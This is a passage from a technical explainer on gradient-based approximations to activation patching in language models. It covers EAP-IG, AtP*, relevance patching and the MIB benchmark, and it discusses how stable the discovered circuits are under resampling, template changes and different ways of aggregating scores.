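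For queries, the repair takes about one extra attention computation. For keys, the time grows with the square of the prompt length, as in ordinary attention. Patching one key changes only one raw score for each later query, so the other weights keep their proportions. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first rises to 0.75, the others must become 0.15 and 0.10. A program therefore needs to calculate only one new weight for each pair of patched key and later query. Recomputing the whole softmax for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Repairing all keys and queries takes less computation than two forward passes.

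### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients is a more general remedy for flat regions. Instead of relying on the slope at the clean prompt, it averages the slopes at several points between the two prompts. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied it to connections and called the result EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. The score of a connection from u to v is

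(z_u,ref − z_u,clean) · (1/m) Σ g_v(k/m), for k = 1 to m.

Here z_u is the output of u, and g_v(t) is the gradient at the input of v when the model runs on a blend of the two prompts. The blend is a weighted average of the vectors that represent the tokens, with weight t on the clean prompt and 1 − t on the reference prompt. The model can process the blend even though it doesn't correspond to any text.

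Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. If the raw score in the attention example moves in a straight line from 0 to 8, the five points are 1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4 and 8. The slopes at these points are 0.140, 0.038, 0.008, 0.002 and 0.0003, which average 0.0375. The estimated effect is 4 × (−8) × 0.0375 = −1.2, which is well short of −2.0 but over 100 times as large as the plain gradient's estimate of −0.011. More steps would bring it closer in this example. In a real model the other components also change along the path, so even infinitely many steps wouldn't exactly reproduce the effect of patching one connection.

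Integrated gradients also solves a problem with some measures of a patch's effect, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predicted probabilities before and after the patch. Without a patch, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. Plain attribution patching uses that gradient and would therefore give every component a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues compared both gradient methods with exact patching of every connection in GPT-2 small, on six tasks. EAP-IG's estimates had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, and the plain gradient's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's errors weren't consistently smaller, and the difference between the two methods' total errors was tiny relative to the errors themselves. A method can have a higher correlation without smaller errors because correlation doesn't depend on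 scale. For example, estimates that are all a tenth of the exact effects would correlate perfectly with them.

EAP-IG was also worse at ranking the full set of connections. But its top 50 or so connections overlapped more with those from exact patching, which made a large difference to some circuits. On a subject-verb agreement task, plain attribution patching underrated the connection from the token embeddings to the first feed-forward block, which all the other methods gave a high score. Its circuits reproduced none of the model's behaviour until they included 1,000 connections. On the indirect object task, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

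*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), on editing a model's knowledge, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), on models that overstate their confidence, both use EAP-IG because plain gradients are unreliable where the model saturates.

### Direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel

A component can influence the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later components. If the two effects have opposite signs and similar sizes, they mostly cancel, so a small relative error in estimating either one can cause a large relative error in the estimated total.

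Suppose patching a component has a direct effect of 2.0 and an indirect effect of −1.8, for a total of 0.2. Suppose also that the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but gives −1.99 for the indirect effect, an error of about 11%. The estimated total is then 0.01, one twentieth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues address this with a method called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer, and combines the resulting estimates Î_ℓ as

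score = (1/(L − 1)) × Σ |Î_ℓ|.

Suppose the whole indirect effect in the example passes through layer 8 of a 12-layer model. Blocking layer 8 leaves only the direct effect, so that estimate is 2.0. Blocking the component's own layer gives zero, which is why the formula divides by L − 1. The other ten estimates stay at 0.01, so the score is (2.0 + 0.1)/11 = 0.19. This is close to the true value of 0.2 only by luck, and with 24 layers the score would be about 0.10. That is still ten times the original estimate, which may be enough to put the component on a shortlist.

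For a model with L layers, GradDrop takes L backward passes for each prompt pair, or the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 if the program reuses intermediate results. With reuse, a 36-layer model needs the equivalent of 18.5 backward passes instead of one. Attribution patching with both this repair and the softmax repair is called AtP*.

Some evidence suggests that cancellation caused the errors. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three badly underrated neurons. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, so each must also have had a large opposing indirect effect. The third had no direct effect, so a conflict between direct and indirect effects can't explain why it was underrated, though several indirect effects may have cancelled each other.

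### Verification and the Pythia comparison

A researcher can check the estimates by actually patching the components, starting with the highest estimate and working down the list. Kramár and colleagues call this verification. Exposing a false positive takes one patched run on each prompt pair. A false negative is harder to find because it is far down the list. If the three most important components have estimated ranks of 1, 2 and 5,000, finding all three takes 5,000 patched runs. A researcher who stops after 100 will miss the third and see no sign of it in those results, so the limit from subset sampling is useful.

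Verifying the estimates can also take far more computation than producing them. For 120 pairs, attribution patching takes the equivalent of 480 forward passes, while verifying 1,000 components takes 120,000.

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues published the first systematic comparison of these methods, on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored either every neuron or every head's query, key, value and output vectors, separately for each token position. They measured effects on the negative log-probability of the correct next token.

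| Test | Clean prompt | Reference prompt | Pairs | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a city | Barcelona | Beijing | 1 | Neurons |
| Indirect object | Michael gives a drink to Jessica | Ashley gives a drink to Michael | 1 | Attention |
| Random text | A passage from a large text collection | An unrelated passage | 1 | Both |
| Indirect object, six names | All combinations of the names | The same, with a third name as the giver | 120 | Attention |
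| "A" or "an" | A noun such as "boat" | A noun such as "apple" | 100 | Neurons |

For each method, they counted the forward passes needed to compute the estimates and then verify components in order of estimated effect until they had found the K largest true effects, for many values of K. A perfect ranking would need only K patches per pair.

Attribution patching clearly needed less computation than subset sampling, the two block-based searches, or patching in random order. On the single pairs, AtP* improved on it by finding important components that attribution patching ranked far too low. The random text was a harder test because the two passages have nothing in common, so a patch changes many things at once. The gradient methods did only slightly worse on it.

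GradDrop helped less on the two distributions. Near-cancellation depends on the prompt pair, so a component that the gradient misses on one pair usually gets a reasonable estimate on others. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend both repairs for a single pair. For a distribution, they recommend the softmax repair alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

These results concern the order of the components, and don't show how close the estimates were to the true effects, which wasn't reported. Two distributions are also a small basis for general advice. Kramár and colleagues found that AtP* ranked components notably worse on the six-name task when the true effects came from denoising, and they had no satisfactory explanation. The saturation example suggests one possible reason, which is that the slope at the clean prompt may be a poor guide to the slope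 at the reference prompt.

### Large components and relevance patching

Component size also affects accuracy. Patching a neuron or one head usually changes the residual stream only slightly, so a linear approximation has a good chance of working. Patching a whole layer or the residual stream itself makes a much larger change. Nanda found the approximation decent for head outputs but bad for the residual stream. Kramár and colleagues recommend gradient estimates for neurons and heads, and ordinary patching for whole layers or groups of layers, which are usually few enough to test individually.

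Normalisation is one reason for the difference. Before each block, the model divides the residual vector by a measure of its size. Suppose the model consists only of this step, and a patch replaces the vector (1, 0) with (0, 1). Both have length 1, so the true output changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The gradient estimate is (1, 1). It adds the new direction but doesn't remove the old one, because slightly shortening a vector has no effect once the model rescales it. Holding the divisor fixed at its clean value gives the right answer, (0, 1). But fixing the divisor can also make the estimate worse. If the patch changes (1, 0) to (1.5, 0), the true output stays at (1, 0). The gradient estimate is correct, but the fixed divisor gives (1.5, 0).

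*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) builds on the idea of holding parts of the model fixed. Its method, relevance patching, still multiplies the change in activation by a number from a backward pass. But it replaces the ordinary gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. It treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant, and each activation function as multiplication by a fixed factor.

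The second rule helps with the GELU function, a smooth version of ReLU that many language models use. Suppose a neuron's input is −0.75 on the clean prompt and 1 on the reference prompt. GELU's output rises from −0.17 to 0.84, a change of 1.01. Its slope at −0.75 is only 0.0008, so the gradient estimate is 1.75 × 0.0008 = 0.001. Relevance patching replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input on the clean prompt, −0.17/−0.75 = 0.23, which gives an estimate of 1.75 × 0.23 = 0.40. This is less than half the true change, but large enough that the neuron no longer looks irrelevant.

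Like attribution patching, relevance patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both on 100 prompt pairs from the indirect object task and measured how well the estimates correlated with real patching effects. They patched only large components: the residual stream and the complete outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks. The table gives the results for five of their eight models, with attribution patching before the slash and relevance patching after it.

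| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

Relevance patching had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons across all eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small. The improvement was largest for feed-forward outputs. One source of error in the gradient estimates for these outputs is the first feed-forward block in GPT-2 small, which works as an extension of the token embeddings and responds to changes very non-linearly.

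The results are much weaker for Qwen2-7B, the largest model. The correlation is 0.62, so the estimates account for only about 38% of the variation in the true effects. None of the rules changes the gradient through the attention softmax, so saturated attention can still produce false negatives.

In a separate test, relevance patching found circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M that were about as faithful as those found by integrated gradients, which needed ten steps.

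### Benchmark results for circuits

*MIB*, published in 2025, compares methods by the circuits they produce instead of by the accuracy of their individual scores. For each method, it builds circuits of different sizes from the highest-scoring connections, patches everything outside them with reference activations, and measures their faithfulness. The circuit–model distance is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 across all sizes. A method whose circuits all have faithfulness 0.8 scores 0.2, and a perfect method scores 0.

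| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
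| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Not run |

Information flow routes is an observational method that scores a connection by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's input. It usually beat random scores but did far worse than the gradient methods. The activation version of integrated gradients blends activations inside the model instead of the input, so the compute it needs also grows with the number of layers.

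*MIB* reports that integrated gradients with blended inputs performed best on average. Its lead over plain attribution patching in circuit–model distance is small, with an average of 0.068 compared with 0.075, and comes mainly from the indirect object task in Qwen. It did better on four of the eleven combinations of model and task, worse on three, and the same on four.

The benchmark's other measure, the area under the faithfulness curve, gives higher scores to circuits that favour the right answer even more strongly than the full model does. Integrated gradients scored highest on this measure in all eleven combinations, several by a wide margin. This suggests that its main strength is finding components that promote the behaviour. A circuit can score well by leaving out components that push against the right answer, so a high score isn't evidence that the circuit describes the model accurately.

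The results for exact patching are harder to explain. Its scores contain no approximation error, yet its circuits for Qwen were much worse than those from gradients. *MIB* ran it on fewer examples to save time, which may be part of the reason. *MIB* also trained a small model with a known circuit and tested how often each method ranked a connection from that circuit above one outside it. Plain attribution patching did so 73% of the time and exact patching only 28%. Noise from a small sample should only pull the figure towards chance, which is 50%, so something else must be involved. *MIB* points out that both methods score each connection separately, while a circuit test ablates many at once. A method's rank in this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how accurately it estimates patching effects.

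The best results since then combine or filter gradient scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged scores from three gradient methods and one method that learns which connections to remove. On the multiple-choice task in Qwen, this reduced the circuit–model distance to 0.04, compared with 0.05 for the best single method. Another team discarded connections whose scores changed sign when it resampled the training data. Its circuits matched or beat those from earlier methods on several tasks, but on the multiple-choice task in Llama their distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

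### Training a model to predict patches

All the estimates so far come from a formula. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead trains language models to predict the result of a patch, using real patches as training examples.

The model under study was Qwen3-8B. Each example used a factual prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" and a reference prompt about another subject, such as Rome. The model's layers were divided into four blocks, and each patch changed the residual stream at one token position throughout one block. The predicting model received the prompt, the position, the layers and the patched-in vector, and had to predict whether the answer would change and what it would be.

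| Predicting model | Entire prediction correct | Content of the answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 18.8% |

The trained copy of Qwen predicted the effects of patching Qwen better than a trained Llama model of similar size did. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a model's internal representations help it learn about its own computations.

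These predictions can't yet replace attribution patching. More than a third of them were wrong, and each covers a quarter of the model's layers instead of a single head or neuron. They also give the new answer but not the size of the effect, which a researcher needs to rank components. Each prediction requires running an 8-billion-parameter model, so it saves little or no computation over performing the patch.

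## How much do the scores change when the inputs are sampled again?

Two researchers who study the same behaviour in the same model will usually use different prompts. Even if both sets of prompts come from the same distribution, the average effects will differ a little, and so may the circuits the researchers build from the highest-scoring components. Méloux and colleagues measured these differences.

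### Resamples and overlap

A researcher with only one dataset can imitate drawing a new sample by using the bootstrap. A program draws n pairs at random from the original n prompt pairs, putting each one back before the next draw, so pairs 1 to 5 might become 1, 1, 3, 4 and 4. A resample of a large dataset leaves out about 37% of the pairs. The averages of resamples vary around the original average about as much as the averages of fresh samples vary around the true average.

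The usual way to compare two circuits is the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one circuit contains connections A, B, C and D and the other contains A, B, C and E, they share three of five connections, so the index is 0.6. The index ranges from 0 for circuits with no connections in common to 1 for identical circuits.

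The index is lower than the share of connections that two circuits have in common, which is three quarters in this example. Two circuits of equal size with an index of J share 2J/(1 + J) of their connections, so an index of 0.56 corresponds to 72% and an index of 0.8 to 89%.

### One hundred resamples

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap resamples for each combination of model and task, then used integrated gradients to find a circuit for each resample. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and a "greater-than" task, in which the model completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" with a later year. They also compared circuits from newly generated datasets and from paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

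| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not run |
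| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not run |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not run |
| Mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80 on the five settings that all three columns cover. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only the agreement circuit in GPT-2 small meets this minimum, and it consists of a single connection.

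When a circuit is small, replacing even one connection changes the index a lot. With the default settings, the indirect object circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has seven connections. Replacing one of them lowers the index to 6/8 = 0.75, and replacing two lowers it to 5/9 = 0.56.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the specific connections fluctuate with the sample, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts. But two new datasets should differ about as much as two bootstrap resamples of the same size, so sampling error alone can't explain why the new datasets gave much higher overlap. For the indirect object task in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for circuits from the new datasets. Differences in the size or content of the datasets probably account for much of the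 gap, so 0.561 is a poor estimate of the instability caused by sampling alone.

### Inputs, estimates and cut-offs

Some of the variation reflects real differences in how much the model relies on a connection from one prompt pair to another. In GPT-2 small, these differences give the exact connection scores a standard deviation that is often about half the mean.

Gradient estimates add their own errors. Méloux and colleagues found that the scores from attribution patching often had a standard deviation larger than their mean. In absolute terms, these scores usually varied less than the exact effects, but their means were smaller still. Missed effects could produce this pattern. Suppose a connection has an effect of 1.0 on every pair, but the gradient estimate is 0 on the half of the pairs where attention is saturated and 1.0 on the rest. The estimates then have a mean of 0.5 and a standard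 deviation of 0.5, although the true effect never varies. Averaging over more pairs gives a more precise estimate of 0.5, which is still half the true effect.

The last step, which turns scores into a circuit, can magnify small differences. In this invented example, two samples give slightly different scores for five heads, and the researcher keeps the top three.

| Head | Score in sample 1 | Score in sample 2 |
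|---|---|---|
| A | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| E | 0.47 | 0.48 |

No score changes by more than 0.03, but the first circuit contains A, B and C and the second contains A, B and D. Their Jaccard index is 2/4 = 0.5.

More data reduces this problem. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, found that the overlap between repeated circuits rose steadily with the number of images. But with any finite sample, components whose scores are close enough to the cut-off can still enter or leave the circuit when the inputs are sampled again.

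The choice of cut-off mostly affects weaker connections. *CIRCUS* (2026) extracted circuits with 25 combinations of pruning settings. Only 625 connections (2.5%) were kept under all 25, but their average influence was about 70 times that of connections kept under only one. Stability predicted the effect of removing a connection less well, with a rank correlation of only 0.29.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search on 1,000 randomly thinned versions of the dataset. It includes a component only if the search selects it often enough, and it leaves borderline cases undecided. The resulting circuits were highly stable across 40 runs with different random seeds, partly because the method leaves out the components most likely to change. The stability therefore applies only to the components it includes.

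### A stable ranking with an unstable circuit

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on two halves of a dataset and found a rank correlation of 0.974. This is compatible with a mean overlap of 0.561 because a rank correlation covers every component, including the many that are clearly important or clearly unimportant, whereas the overlap (Jaccard index) depends on which components fall just above the cut-off. In the five-head example, the rank correlation is 0.9 and the overlap is 0.5.

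The same noise can produce a high rank correlation between two samples' scores and a much lower overlap between their top components. Suppose the scores from two samples follow a normal distribution and have a rank correlation of 0.974. The components in the top tenth of each sample would have a Jaccard index of about 0.74, and those in the top thousandth about 0.55. In GPT-2 small, the top thousandth is a circuit of 32 connections. Real scores usually include a few very large values, which are more likely to rank near the top in both samples, so the actual overlap could be higher.

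The scores probably also differed in how noisy they were. Huang ablated each head directly, so the scores contained no gradient error, and a ranking of 144 heads has fewer near-ties than a ranking of 32,491 connections. The correlation of 0.974 comes from one split of one simple copying task, so it shows that a ranking of heads can be very stable but doesn't establish how often this happens.

### Conductance scores

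Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute part of the instability to the way integrated gradients weights its steps. Because the method multiplies the average gradient between the reference prompt and the clean prompt by the component's total change in activation, every step has the same weight, even if the activation hardly moves during it. Conductance instead multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step:

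integrated gradients = (a_K − a_0) × (1/K) Σ g_k,

conductance = Σ g_k × (a_(k+1) − a_k), for k = 0 to K − 1.

Here a_k is the activation after k of the K steps, and g_k is the gradient at that point. The example below, adapted from their proof, shows the difference for two components over three steps.

| Step | Change in A | Gradient for A | Change in B | Gradient for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
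| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

A's activation changes most in the second step, where it has no influence on the output. A's true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67, and conductance gives the same value. Integrated gradients multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3, which gives 1.11. Both methods give B its true effect of 1, so integrated gradients wrongly ranks A above B.

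Wu, Tonin and Cevher prove that conductance ranks components in the same order as patching when each component contributes to the output through a separate branch. In a transformer, components feed into one another, so the guarantee doesn't apply to whole models.

The stability test covered two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. For each task, it used four samples of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000. Circuits were found separately for each sentence template and then compared. Circuits found with conductance overlapped about as much as those found with integrated gradients, or more. They weren't consistently more faithful, so the main benefit is repeatability. Both methods used 200 steps per prompt, 40 times as many as Hanna and colleagues used, so researchers who use fewer steps can't assume the same improvement.

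The proof explains why conductance can be more accurate, but not directly why its scores are more stable. A method that made the same error on every prompt would be inaccurate but repeatable. Conductance is more stable only if the errors of integrated gradients differ between prompts. They plausibly do, because a component's activation follows a different path on each prompt.

### Circuits that differ between templates

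Wu, Tonin and Cevher also used conductance to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two clear groups by sentence template. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Templates also mattered in the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M.

A circuit found on one template can fail badly on another. The prompts "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" should both continue with a verb. The output measure was the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones. The circuits for these two prompts overlapped little, with a Jaccard index of 0.126.

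| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

With the circuit from the senators prompt, the model preferred the wrong verb forms after "The teachers the parent". With the circuit from the teachers prompt, the model kept most of its preference for the right forms on the senators prompt. A circuit found on one prompt can therefore fail on another, but one pair of prompts isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

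*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also found template-dependent circuits for the indirect object task, using a method that traces information through the model without patching. Sun found groups of related inputs without using a cut-off to select connections for a circuit. He divided addition problems into 64 types by how many digits each number had, scored every connection in Gemma-2-2B for each type, and compared the rankings. When he linked types with a rank correlation of at least 0.6, they formed roughly five families, such as problems in which both numbers have the same length. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number, even though the order doesn't affect the sum. In some cases, reversing the order also changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. At a threshold of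 0.4, all 64 types joined into one family, which suggests that they share some important connections.

### Does a task have one circuit?

Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible because people can phrase the task in endlessly many ways. If so, steering a model by changing a known circuit would be unreliable on untested templates.

Méloux and colleagues compared circuits for whole datasets, not for single prompts, so the high overlap they found under paraphrase need not contradict this. Suppose a model uses connections A and B for half of the prompts and C and D for the other half. Every large, balanced sample gives the same average circuit, containing all four connections, so the overlap between samples is 1 even though the overlap between prompts from different halves is 0. A circuit can therefore be stable because each dataset contains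 the same mixture of templates. Paraphrases may also change the wording less than a new grammatical construction does.

The stable result under paraphrase is therefore weak evidence for a single mechanism. Low overlap is also weak evidence for separate mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task and varied only how common the tokens were. They built each circuit by removing connections one at a time as long as the patched model's output stayed close to the original. When they repeated the search with new prompts from the same frequency band, the mean overlap ranged from 0.795 in the smallest model to 0.385 in the largest.

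Despite this, the circuits functioned similarly. Connections selected for only one frequency band improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the band they were selected for. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When several connections are interchangeable, a search that removes one at a time can keep any of them, so small changes in the data can alter the circuit without any change in what the model does.

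Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Their method detected both different connections and different behaviour in those models. But varying token frequency is a milder change than varying grammar, so the result doesn't rule out separate circuits for different templates.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher's experiments with small code models also suggest that circuits overlap more than their conclusion implies. In a densely connected model, circuits for choosing the right closing quotation mark had an average Jaccard index of 0.37 across templates, equivalent to two circuits sharing about half their connections. These circuits contained about 5% of the model's connections, so two random circuits would score about 0.03. Training models to have very few nonzero weights didn't merge the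 circuits, and they often overlapped less.

There is good evidence that circuits depend on the prompt template, but not enough to show that no task has a comprehensive circuit. A stronger test would be to run the circuits from each template on many prompts from every other template and check whether a common set of components could handle them all.

### What an average hides

An average can hide other differences besides those between templates. The three components in this invented example affect the output in different ways.

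| Component | Effect on individual pairs | Average effect | Average absolute effect | Median effect | Largest absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 on half, −0.5 on half | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | +0.3 on every pair | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | +3.0 for one name in 20, otherwise 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 3.0 |

B ranks first by signed average effect, A by average absolute effect and C by largest effect. All three rankings are correct because they measure different things. The signed average effect measures how patching the component would change the output over the whole distribution. The average absolute effect measures how much patching typically changes the output on one pair, in either direction.

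Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation in A but makes noise harder to remove. Suppose a component has no effect on any pair, and a gradient method estimates its effect with random errors of standard deviation 0.2. Averaging the signed estimates over more pairs brings the score towards zero, but the average of their absolute values stays near 0.16 however many pairs the researcher uses. Exact patching avoids this problem because it measures an effect of zero as zero.

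Neither kind of average reveals a component like C. A researcher who suspects that names matter can average separately for each name. In the six-name version of the indirect object task, each name is the right answer in 20 of the 120 pairs, so each average uses a sixth of the data, and the researcher needs a larger sample to get the same precision. If the relevant feature is unknown, the researcher can keep the individual effects and check their spread and largest values, which can at least show that the average leaves something out.

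A median hides C entirely, and in practice, choosing the median over the sum can also change which connections end up in a circuit. When Méloux and colleagues aggregated scores by the median instead of the sum, the indirect object circuit for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct went from seven connections to six, and only two were in both circuits. In GPT-2 small, the same change left all 20 connections in place.

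The sign of a score also affects which connections a circuit includes. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), the competition entry that discarded connections with unstable signs, found that 9.1% of connections had both positive and negative scores across ten samples for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, and 6.5% did for a multiple-choice task in Qwen-2.5. Signs change mainly for connections whose average score is close to zero compared with its sampling error. If the true average is two standard errors from zero, ten independent samples will include both signs only about 21% of the time.

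According to the same entry, ranking by absolute value can select too many connections with negative scores, which makes the circuit less faithful. Its method therefore reserves part of the circuit for the connections with the highest positive scores, then fills the rest by absolute value.

Averaging or summing over token positions raises similar problems. A connection that helps at one position and hurts at another can end up with a score near zero. Taking absolute values first avoids this, but it favours connections with small effects at many positions. An effect of 0.1 at each of 15 positions adds up to 1.5 and outranks an effect of 1.0 at a single position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) therefore scores connections separately by position.

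### Extreme faithfulness on single prompts

A circuit that works well on average can have an absurd faithfulness score on one prompt. For a single prompt pair, Wu, Tonin and Cevher define faithfulness as

change in the circuit's output / change in the full model's output,

where both changes are from the reference prompt to the clean prompt. A perfect circuit scores 1, and unfaithfulness is the distance from 1. On one agreement prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 connections but rose to around 80 for a larger circuit.

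They found that such scores usually occur when the full model's output hardly changes, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Two invented prompts illustrate this.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the full model | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Change in the circuit | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Faithfulness | 21 | 0.625 |
| Difference between circuit and model | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Prompt 1 has by far the worse faithfulness score, even though the circuit is closer to the model on that prompt. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, prompts with smaller changes in the full model tended to have worse faithfulness scores but smaller differences between the circuit and the model.

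The pattern also arises because the scores are spread more evenly over the model's connections when it responds weakly to a prompt. The strongest connections then account for less of the total, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the behaviour. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that moving to a prompt that the model responds to more strongly mainly raises the scores of connections that are already important.

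They recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing. In the example, this gives 0.71 / 0.81 = 0.88, whereas averaging the two faithfulness scores gives 10.8. The first figure much better describes how closely the circuit matches the model overall.

Their argument that extreme scores are mostly harmless is convincing for comparisons of average performance, but weaker for explaining the model's behavior on a particular prompt. On prompt 1, the circuit shows a clear response that the full model doesn't have, perhaps because the circuit leaves out components that normally cancel it. This is a real error, although the faithfulness score exaggerates its size.

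### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

A model could use the same circuit for almost any task, even if that circuit keeps reappearing. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both whether circuits reappear and whether they are specific to a task, using five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks included addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they used integrated gradients or relevance patching to select the top 10% of components. They defined the task circuit as all the components selected for at least half of that task's prompts.

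To measure consistency, they calculated how much of each prompt's circuit belonged to the task circuit. To measure specificity, they zeroed the task circuit and recorded the drop in accuracy on that task, then subtracted the average drop caused by zeroing the other five tasks' circuits. The table gives the figure for integrated gradients before the slash and the figure for relevance patching after it.

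| What they scored | Share of each prompt's circuit in the task circuit (median) | Extra drop from a task's own circuit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feed-forward blocks | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 |
| Single neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent but barely specific. Circuits of neurons were specific, but few of the same neurons recurred. Zeroing those that did usually caused far more damage than zeroing random neurons, although it didn't change accuracy on the indirect object task.

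The size of the components explains part of the contrast. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and 26 feed-forward blocks, so the top 10% contains about 23 components. With integrated gradients, over 90% of the components in the Gemma task circuits were feed-forward blocks. A circuit that includes nearly every block will be similar for any prompt or task, so its consistency is weak evidence of how the model solves the task. Zeroing so many blocks may also damage the model so broadly that accuracy no longer indicates which task depends on them most. Li and Subramani repeated the tests with mean ablation, which is usually less disruptive, and reached the same conclusions.

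They also zeroed the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. Zeroing those for addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, zeroing the components hurt other tasks about as much as the intended one, or more.

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits found with integrated gradients shared 17 components, of which 14 were feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the start-of-text marker. The other two attended to relevant tokens in every task, so they may perform a general function that many behaviours depend on.

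## How do interactions between components distort patching scores?

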